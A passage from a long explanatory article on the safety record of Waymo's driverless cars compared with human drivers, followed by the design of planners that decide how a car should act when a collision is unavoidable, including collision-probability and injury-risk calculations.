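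The percentages imply that the serious-injury rate is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. With a count that small, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance. Even 8.8 crashes would be 0.03 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because the hub covers surface streets.

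They then count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. In most collisions, a robotaxi company records only its own car, so comparing its rate with total crashes per mile would make its cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

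NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers divide the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, and the differences there are at least as large.

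The last adjustment is for location, because crash rates vary within a county and tend to be higher in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving. The researchers weight each small area's human crash rate by that area's share of Waymo's miles. After this step, the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

### An independent check

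Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Their answer was yes or maybe for 22%. With this method, they avoided estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

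Of these crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as the figure on Waymo's hub.

The agreement is weaker for individual cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall rate was only 35% lower than the human rate, and its injury rate about 76% lower, compared with 90% on the hub now. Their human injury rate for San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of the hub's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of that gap. Most of the rest presumably comes from location, since they averaged over the whole urban area, while the hub's benchmark is weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable,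 but for a reader who distrusts it, the San Francisco figure is the least certain on the hub.

Small numbers limit the study too. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had driven very few miles there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but that figure is based on three crashes, and the margin of error runs from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. The hub's larger record shows nine injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 were expected.

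### What critics say

City totals are a poor test of Waymo's safety. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that streets have not become safer where Waymo operates. In San Francisco, traffic injuries went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. (The article gives the increase in injuries as 2.6%, but it is 0.4%.) In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, however, human drivers covered about 4,400 miles for every mile by a driverless Waymo. Waymo's share in San Francisco has grown since, but a fleet that drives such a small fraction of the miles could have a perfect record without visibly changing the total.

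The choice of comparison is more open to criticism. Human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not make a vehicle "safe", because it reflects how people do drive rather than how well they could. Waymo accepts that a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be useful but says that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. It does cite research, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, injury claims were 90% lower.

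Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had no occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all American operators. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, against 28% of those with automated vehicles. The figure for automated vehicles rises to 44% when only occupied ones are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by 82%. That is a good answer for the overall comparison, but it doesn't measure the risk to passengers.

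The hub also misses some harm that a Waymo causes without touching anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a case from October 2025, when a Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. After two minutes, an SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo counts only crashes in which something makes contact with its car, because crashes by human drivers are counted the same way in police data. This makes the comparison fair, but a fleet that stops in odd places could cause more harm of this kind than human drivers do.

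Finally, Waymo chooses which results to display. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it refocused the site on the most severe outcomes in June 2025. There is a sound reason for this, since severe crashes are the best documented for both Waymo and human drivers, but they are also the crashes where Waymo's advantage is largest.

### Other operators

The data for other companies include crash counts but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, and ten for Zoox. They thought the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 16% of Waymo's. These percentages are shares of each company's crashes, so they don't show how often its cars crash.

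Understanding AI found five injury crashes for Zoox and two for May Mobility between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some with safety drivers on board. Tesla reported none in that period, but it redacts almost everything important from its reports, including the description of what happened. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data. Waymo's low crash rates therefore cannot be used to estimate the rates for the whole industry.

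### What the remaining crashes consist of

Waymo's advantage varies greatly with the type of crash. These are the injury crashes on its hub, leaving out a few smaller groups:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
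| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the total for human drivers and almost half for Waymo. The table doesn't show which vehicle struck the other, so Waymo's higher share doesn't establish that its cars are bad at keeping their distance.

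Understanding AI reviewed the federal reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of these crashes, and the Waymo rear-ended another vehicle in none of them. Jang found the same pattern across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because each two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

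If human drivers strike and get struck equally often, the car would have been hit from behind in roughly 85 of the 169 expected crashes. Nearly all of Waymo's 88 crashes seem to be of this kind. Its cars almost never hit others from behind, but other drivers hit them about as often as they would hit a human-driven car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers, but this was based on only 13 crashes, and the margin of error just includes no difference.

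A different choice by the software might have prevented some of the 48 crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind, even though the other driver would usually take the blame. In 24 of them the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, much like Goodall's boxed-in car, and it is hard to see what it should have done. But in another 13 it was moving. In a couple of cases it may have braked for something that wasn't there, once after detecting "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", and at least one car was stopped in a no-stopping zone.

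Of the remaining 30 crashes, 12 involved someone hitting a stopped Waymo from another direction, 12 involved someone hitting a moving Waymo, and two involved no contact with the Waymo. Understanding AI considered responsibility mixed or unclear in the last four. The newsletter relied on Waymo's own descriptions, so its classifications call for some caution. When Jang had a language model read such accounts, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 cases where the coded points of contact showed that it was. Jang's one-to-eight ratio avoids this problem because it uses the coded data.

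### Deaths and the rule of three

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive a very long way without one and still not be safer than human drivers. The "rule of three" estimates how far a fleet must drive without a fatal crash to demonstrate a given level of safety. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. N miles without a fatal crash therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/N.

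The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles (3 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million) without a death. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles. Goodall cited a similar figure of 300 million miles in 2014, but that was for 99% confidence and was based on the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which is higher than the number of deaths.

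By coincidence, Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance the rule demands. A spotless record would only just have matched the national rate, and the record is not spotless. Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August 2026, none of them judged to be the Waymo's fault:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was standing in traffic when a speeding car set off a chain of impacts that reached it from behind. One person died and seven were injured, according to NBC Bay Area.
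- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a Waymo slowed to turn into a parking lot and yielded to a pedestrian. The federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a motorcyclist hitting its rear corner and falling into the road, where a car in the next lane was coming through. The motorcyclist died in hospital.
- In Dallas in August 2026, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo travelling at about 24 mph. It slowed but still made contact, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports.

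The Dallas crash falls outside the hub's period and cities, which leaves two crashes. With two events, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, so Waymo's rate could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, though the best estimate is 0.7. The national death rate is also the wrong comparison, because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues report a closer match, with 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, an average human driver covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes.

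Two deaths is fewer than the six expected from human drivers, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence suggests fewer deaths but is not conclusive, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report fatalities separately. Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused would give zero deaths and an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, but the human figure would then also have to exclude every crash that somebody else caused.

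### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest official account is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary statement, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger and was heading north at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but still hit her, near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

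Waymo said in a blog post that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The NTSB confirmed the 17 mph and the braking in its statement but gave no impact speed. Local police called it a low-speed, "non-injury" collision and noted that the child had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to WRGA News (2026).

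The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a second federal investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and raises the question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its statement in March.

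The reported speeds give a partial answer. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the Waymo from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. If the Waymo had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit that applied 40 feet earlier, and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. She had also come from its left and nearly cleared its path, so it might have missed her if it had arrived a fraction of a second later.

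Once the child appeared, braking could no longer prevent the collision, but a slightly lower speed a few seconds earlier probably would have. An attentive human driver at 17 mph would very likely have hit her harder, since people take longer to brake, but a cautious parent who knew the street might have been driving at 10 mph. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the car had to choose between her and somebody else.

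### How often dilemma situations occur

No operator or regulator appears to have published a count of dilemma situations. The closest measurement of how often crashes are unavoidable is a simulation that Waymo describes on its hub. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. It could not avoid the other 18%, though another system might have, and only some of those crashes would have offered a choice of whom to endanger.

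Understanding AI describes no dilemma in any of the 78 serious crashes it covers. If none occurred, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 4% of serious crashes involve a dilemma. Waymo drove at least 100 million miles in those months, so there would be fewer than one such crash per 33 million miles. Both limits are unreliable, because a crash report would seldom reveal a dilemma.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical report, from Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV travelling at high speed crossed three lanes against the direction of traffic. The Waymo began to slow, the two vehicles collided head-on, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries. The report describes what each vehicle did and what it hit, but not whether the Waymo could have swerved, who was in the lane beside it,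 or what probability its software assigned to each outcome. Regulators designed these reports to find defects, and the operator writes them. Jang found that the written accounts omit even simple facts, failing to mention an airbag in 18% of the crashes where one had deployed.

Milder conflicts are easier to find. Six of the 78 Waymos were rear-ended while yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and another was rear-ended in Phoenix after braking for a dog. Slowing for a pedestrian can endanger someone behind the car, as it did the motorcyclist in Tempe. The federal report does not establish whether the Waymo had detected the motorcycle or could have slowed more gently.

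Any count of dilemmas would have to come from the planner's own logs, which hold the trajectories it considered and the collision probability of each. A planner like Geisslinger's, which sorts trajectories by validity, could record every moment when no trajectory met the highest validity level, along with which people's risk differed between the remaining options. Such a log would also include dilemmas that never appear in crash databases because someone else braked in time to prevent a crash.

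## Deciding when a collision counts as unavoidable

A planner with a special rule for unavoidable collisions needs a test for recognising them. The test has to rely on estimates of braking power, free space and other people's movements, and researchers who have defined such tests disagree on the details.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts objects into a car's path to test whether driving models react, defines unavoidable collisions by braking alone. A collision counts as unavoidable if no constant deceleration of up to 8 m/s² along the car's original path would prevent an at-fault collision within four seconds. At the shortest look-ahead time, half a second, 22% of cases in one dataset and 28% in the other were unavoidable, while none were at longer times.

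*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which generates simulated crashes to find faults in driving software, also considers the space beside the car. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 m of room to the side, or more room ahead than its stopping distance at 6.5 m/s² plus 1.5 m. At 50 km/h, the threshold for room ahead is 16.3 m, whereas a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 12.1 m. If a person is 14 m ahead and there is no room to the side, the collision is therefore unavoidable by the *Teach-to-Crash* test but avoidable by a standard that assumes braking at 8 m/s². The share of collisions that the *Teach-to-Crash* test counts as avoidable also depends on the driver. It was 40% when the simulator's built-in autopilot drove and 84% when a learned driving model did.

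Researchers use these tests to label crashes, but a planner has to determine before a crash whether it is unavoidable. The planner's designers must first choose whether that result should change how it plans.

### A separate rule for unavoidable collisions

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans and colleagues use a Markov decision process. This is a model made up of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Their planner works as follows:

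1. It scores every possible step. A step without a collision earns a score for progress along the route, minus costs for breaking traffic rules and for getting close to other people. A step that ends in a collision gets a fixed penalty, multiplied by a weight for the road user involved.
2. It works out the value of each state, which is the best total the car can expect from there on: V(s) = max over actions of [R + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)]. Here R is the immediate score, P(s′) is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and γ makes later scores count for less. The planner repeats the calculation until the values settle.
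3. For each state, it checks whether every available action would result in a collision.
4. If at least one action avoids a collision, it chooses the action with the highest value.
5. If none does, it drops that criterion and compares the actions by the expected harm to each person, along with each person's ethical valence.

The change in step 5 is necessary because the penalty in step 1 does not depend on impact speed. A planner that kept using it would give the same penalty to a bump at 10 km/h and a crash at 50 km/h with the same road user. Evans and colleagues add that progress and distance from others no longer make sense as criteria once every action ends in a collision.

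They call any such state a dilemma, so their test would also detect Goodall's boxed-in car, which has hardly any choice about whom to endanger. The test also depends on an unstated probability threshold. Actions have uncertain results, so someone has to decide whether an action with a 60% chance of a collision counts as one that "results in a collision".

### Validity levels

Geisslinger and colleagues avoid asking whether a collision is unavoidable. Their planner relies instead on its four validity levels, which Geisslinger and colleagues name in a diagram. From best to worst, they are:

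- valid;
- invalid because the risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk;
- invalid because the planned trajectory contains a collision;
- physically invalid, meaning that the car could not drive it.

The planner considers only the trajectories in the best level that has any, and its cost function includes comfort and progress only if that is the top level.

In an invented example, braking hard has a risk cost of 0.05 and a comfort cost of 0.04, while braking gently has a risk cost of 0.07 and no comfort cost. If both options are valid, the planner brakes gently, because that has a total cost of 0.07, compared with 0.09 for braking hard. If both exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the planner ignores comfort and brakes hard, which has the lower risk cost.

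This change happens when every trajectory exceeds the risk limit, which can be well before a collision is unavoidable. The car then gives up comfort and speed while it may still have a good chance of avoiding everyone, which seems the right time to give them up. A later section covers where to set the limit.

Because the levels are strictly ordered, the planner can choose the trajectory with the higher expected harm. Suppose one trajectory squeezes between two cyclists with an expected harm of 0.20, and another gently bumps a parked car with an expected harm of 0.01. If the first exceeds the risk limit but contains no planned collision, it belongs to a higher level than the second, so the planner would choose it without comparing their expected harms.

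### Dilemmas as the limit of ordinary risk

In 2020, the European Commission's expert group on driverless vehicles instead treated dilemmas as the limit case of risk management. It advised policymakers that they could let a car's behaviour in a dilemma follow from the principles it uses to distribute risk in all other traffic situations. The closer a moving car is when someone steps out in front of it, the higher the collision probability of even its best trajectory, which might rise from 1% to 30% and then to 99%. The group doubted that anyone could pinpoint where on such a scale risk management becomes a genuine dilemma.

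A planner built on this view needs no separate mode for unavoidable collisions, because it computes everyone's risk in the same way whether a collision is 1% or 99% likely. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the group in support of their approach, and their planner comes close to this view because it applies one risk formula at every level of risk. But its behavior changes abruptly when no valid trajectory remains. A designer could smooth out that change by gradually reducing the weight on comfort as risk rises.

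Ordinary driving costs can be removed when the risk is high, without a yes-or-no test for unavoidable collisions. This would address an objection Evans and colleagues could raise, that those costs shouldn't influence a decision about whom to injure.

The expert group would accept a car's behaviour in a dilemma by default if the car had followed the group's principles throughout the events leading up to it and no reasonable and practicable earlier action would have prevented it. The people who review a crash therefore have to decide whether the dilemma was avoidable, with more time and better data than the car had.

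### Computing the collision probability

All of these designs depend on collision probabilities. Geisslinger and colleagues represent each road user's position with a bell curve called a bivariate normal distribution, using a separate curve for each moment in the near future. Each curve is defined by five numbers. Two give the most likely position, and two give the standard deviations, which measure how far the true position typically differs from it along each axis. The fifth is a correlation, which tilts the curve if, for example, a person is walking diagonally and might be further along than expected.

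The planner then measures how much of the curve lies over the area where the two road users would touch, given their shapes:

p(t) = ∬ f(x, y) dx dy, taken over that area

Here f is the height of the bell curve. If the correlation is zero and the area is a rectangle aligned with the axes, the result is the lengthways probability multiplied by the sideways probability.

Suppose a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. A pedestrian is at the kerb, 2.4 m to the side of the car's centre line, and will most likely stay there. She takes up 0.25 m in each direction from her own centre, so the car can hit her only if her centre is within 2.5 m of the car's centre lengthways and 1.2 m sideways. The car draws level with her after 1.5 seconds. The standard deviation of her predicted position is 0.4 m in each direction after one second and grows in proportion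 to time.

| Time | Her most likely position along the road, relative to the car's centre | Chance of overlap lengthways | Chance of overlap sideways | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 2 m ahead | 83% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 1.4 s | 1 m ahead | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 s | level | 100% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.6 s | 1 m behind | 99% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1.7 s | 2 m behind | 77% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
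| 1.8 s | 3 m behind | 24% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

The planner needs a single figure for her. The sum of the last column, about 12%, is too high because it counts the same event several times. A person in the car's way at 1.5 seconds will probably still be there at 1.6 seconds. Checking twenty moments per second instead of ten would roughly double the sum, though the street would be no more dangerous.

Geisslinger and colleagues take the maximum over time, which is 3.0% here. (Strictly, they take the maximum of probability times harm, which picks out the same moment if the harm stays constant.) This avoids double counting, but if the individual figures are correct, the overall probability is at least 3.0% and may be higher, because she might be clear of the car at 1.6 seconds and in its way at 1.7. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) instead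 gives each future moment a weight that depends partly on the rate at which road users avoid collisions, then adds up the weighted probabilities.

For several road users, the usual method is to multiply their chances of *not* being hit:

p(any collision) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the same trajectory carries a 3% chance of hitting the pedestrian, a 2% chance of hitting an oncoming car and a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist, the chance of hitting at least one of them is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 5.9%. Adding the three chances gives nearly the same figure, 6%, but two chances of 60% would add up to an impossible 120%, while the formula gives 84%.

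The formula holds only if the collisions are independent. They are not independent if the pedestrian steps out and the cyclist swerves to avoid her, because one event then raises both probabilities. Geisslinger and colleagues put risks rather than probabilities into the formula, and they use it only to check their own car's combined risk against the maximum. They cite "information asymmetry" as the reason for checking only their own car, presumably because the planner can list the collisions that car might have but not all those that other people face.

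### Switching too early or too late

A planner that models uncertainty with a bell curve never predicts a collision with complete certainty, because the curve never reaches zero. If the planner has a separate rule for unavoidable collisions, it needs a threshold for applying it. The rule applies when every trajectory has a collision probability above that threshold.

Switching too late leaves less distance for braking. In the earlier example of an unavoidable collision with a person 10 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h, prompt braking reduced the impact speed to 32 km/h. If the car continues at full speed for another half-second because its planner still predicts a way past, it hits the person at 49 km/h, which is far more likely to kill them.

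Switching too early can cause an avoidable crash. In ordinary driving, the planner that Evans and colleagues build on excludes manoeuvres that end in a collision. After the switch, it can choose them. Suppose that braking in lane carries a 20% chance of hitting a pedestrian with a harm of 0.6, while steering into a parked car is certain to cause the passenger a harm of 0.1. The expected harms are 0.12 and 0.10, so the planner steers into the parked car. If the true chance of hitting the pedestrian was only 10%, braking had an expected harm of 0.06, and the planner has injured its passenger to prevent a collision that probably would not have happened.

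Overconfident predictions can cause both mistakes. A prediction is overconfident if its bell curve is too narrow for its actual errors. The table below shows the collision probability when the true standard deviation is 0.5 m and the planner uses 0.25 m. For simplicity, it includes only one edge of the area where contact would occur.

| Most likely position of the other person | Correct probability | Overconfident probability |
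|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m clear of the car | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 m inside the area of contact | 84% | 98% |

Overconfidence pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%. Suppose each row describes the car's best remaining trajectory. With a threshold of 10%, the overconfident planner should switch in the first case but doesn't. With a threshold of 90%, it switches in the second case and gives up a 16% chance of missing the person. Moving the threshold therefore replaces one mistake with the other. The remedy is to check the predicted probabilities against what people then did.

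Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in their risk model influences the planner's ethical decisions. Their model includes only uncertainty about where other people will go, and leaves out errors in detecting them and controlling the car. That omission alone would tend to make its bell curves too narrow.

The car's assumptions about itself can also be wrong. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how actual conditions can differ from those a controller assumes, for example after a tyre blowout or a sensor fault. If a planner is set to assume braking at 8 m/s² on a road that allows only 4 m/s², it calculates a stopping distance of 12 m from 50 km/h when the car needs 24 m. It will therefore classify many collisions as avoidable until it is too late.

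A system that switches between modes can also flip rapidly back and forth. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Algorithms for Unmanned Aerial and Ground Vehicles* (2025) describes a robot with a routine mode and an avoidance mode. When distance alone determined the return to routine mode, the robot immediately switched back to avoidance. Making it stay in avoidance mode for a minimum time, such as 1.5 seconds, solved the problem. That delay suits a slow robot, but a car at 50 km/h covers 21 m in 1.5 seconds, and the collision might be over by then.

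Such mistakes matter less in a planner with validity levels, which applies the same risk formula before and after the switch. Switching too early mainly makes the trip slower and less comfortable, though abrupt braking can also endanger the people behind. In a simulation of 2,000 scenarios, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023) found that lower risk thresholds, which trigger the switch sooner, can reduce risk.

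### Should the car simply brake?

A planner still does something in an unavoidable collision, even if it has no rule for one. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) reports that most of the planning methods it reviews forbid collisions outright, which can halt the vehicle, as in the freezing robot problem. Some engineers would make stopping the deliberate rule, so that the vehicle brakes, stays in its lane, and does not choose between people.

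Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), a philosopher and a lawyer, argue in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that society has to choose what a car should do in a dilemma, and they want regulators to settle this in advance. According to Hölzer's (2025) review in *Enter Technico*, they hold that people must "decide who to save and who to kill". They consider it permissible to redirect a car to avoid greater harm, such as by swerving to save a larger group, but not to use a person as a means of stopping it. For example, if an empty car with failed brakes were heading for five pedestrians, they would not allow a small car with one passenger to be steered into its path, even if that were the only way to stop it.

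Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though the review gives a personal view. The book presents its arguments as a dialogue between two professors, and Hölzer adds an engineer called Technico, who concludes that braking must be the default. The main reasons are these:

- Current systems cannot reliably detect someone's age or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are present.
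- Swerving adds risks that the car cannot estimate well. People it has not detected may be in the way, and those it has detected may react unpredictably. Off the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle.
- A dilemma most likely starts with somebody breaking the law, and it seems wrong to put law-abiding people in the next lane at risk to save that person.

Hölzer also disputes some of the book's evidence. Paulo and Kirchmair say that 81.6% of people in one survey preferred to save as many lives as possible even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary material and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment. If so, the book loses much of its support for swerving towards the smaller group.

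Existing rules lean towards braking. Hölzer cites UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that drive by themselves but can ask a person to take over. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The manoeuvre is at least as safe for the occupants and for other road users as braking.
2. It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
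3. It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

The second condition settles many dilemmas because the car may not swerve if it would hit somebody else, however many people swerving would save. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is less specific. It requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh people by personal characteristics. Hölzer infers that under this law a car may swerve only if it can foresee the result well enough. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, calls the law's treatment of dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

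For *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) read 86 reports from 29 companies with permits to test in California. In these reports, the companies accept that accidents will continue but do not discuss trolley-type dilemmas, although some hint at concern about them. The companies seem to aim to minimise liability by following traffic rules, relying on collision avoidance and speeding up investigations. Braking in lane would fit that strategy, since a car that does so will seldom be at fault. But companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, so we cannot infer from the omission how the cars would behave.

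The main reply to the brake-only position is that braking also affects who gets hurt. *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles*, from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital topics, notes that even routine decisions about braking and following distance determine how much risk each person bears. Consider a car at 50 km/h that detects someone 20 m ahead. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it can just stop in time by braking at 5.6 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 5 m short of the person, which gives them a safety margin but leaves a motorcyclist close behind with less room. Choosing how hard to brake therefore distributes risk between the two, even if the car is only allowed to brake. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair similarly describe doing nothing evasive as a conscious decision to let "fate" take its course.

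Braking also does not help the car at the red light with a truck approaching from behind, and it does little on ice. The person in front is not always the one who broke the law. In the Dallas crash in August 2026, another vehicle had thrown the pedestrian into the Waymo's path.

Hölzer's point about uncertainty is harder to answer. A planner that compares many trajectories tends to select one whose risk it has underestimated, so it should not swerve whenever its estimate of expected harm favours swerving, even if that estimate accounts for uncertainty. Suppose ten possible swerves each carry a true collision probability of 10%, and the planner's estimates range from 5% to 15%. It will choose the swerve estimated at 5% over braking with a well-established probability of 8%, although the swerve's true probability is 10%. A default in favour of braking protects against this error, especially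 while predictions remain overconfident.

Such a default reduces the number of moral parameters but does not remove them. Regulation 157 calls for the car to compare the safety of two manoeuvres for everyone involved, which requires a scale for harm and a way of adding it up. A designer also has to decide how much better a swerve must look before the car may attempt it. If estimates for swerving are often wrong by a factor of two, the planner might require the estimated risk of a swerve to be less than half that of braking. In the example above, the 5% swerve would fail that test and the car would brake. A swerve would pass easily if the car would otherwise almost certainly hit a child and the lane it swerved into was almost certainly empty.

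## Choosing a scale for harm

Before a car can compare braking with swerving, it needs a number for how badly each option would hurt each person. Several published planners base that number on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which specialists in crash medicine use to grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (the worst). A person's MAIS is the highest grade among their injuries, so MAIS3+ means that at least one injury is "serious" or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm as the probability of such an injury. A harm of 0.16 therefore means a 16% chance of a serious or worse injury, not an injury 16% as bad as death.

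### From speed to delta-v

Their calculation has two steps. The first finds each road user's delta-v. For road user A in a collision with road user B, it is

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. It equals the sum of their speeds in a head-on crash and the difference when one car runs into the back of another. The fraction in front divides that speed between them according to mass, assuming they move together after the impact.

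Suppose an 1,800 kg car and a 1,200 kg car meet head-on, each travelling at 10 m/s. They approach each other at 20 m/s, but the change in velocity (delta-v) is 8 m/s for the heavier car and 12 m/s for the lighter one. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) gives a formula for the risk of death in a frontal crash, (Δv ÷ 71)⁴, with delta-v in miles per hour. By this formula, the risk is 0.4% in the heavier car and 2% in the lighter one.

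With a pedestrian, the difference is far larger. Take the car from the stopping-distance example, which brakes from 50 km/h but still reaches someone at 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h. If the car weighs 1,800 kg and the pedestrian weighs 80 kg and is standing still, the results are:

- Pedestrian: 1,800 ÷ 1,880 × 8.8 ≈ 8.4 m/s.
- Car: 80 ÷ 1,880 × 8.8 ≈ 0.4 m/s.

For the people in the car, the same formula puts the risk of death at about one in 50 million.

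### From delta-v to a probability of injury

The second step turns delta-v into harm with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

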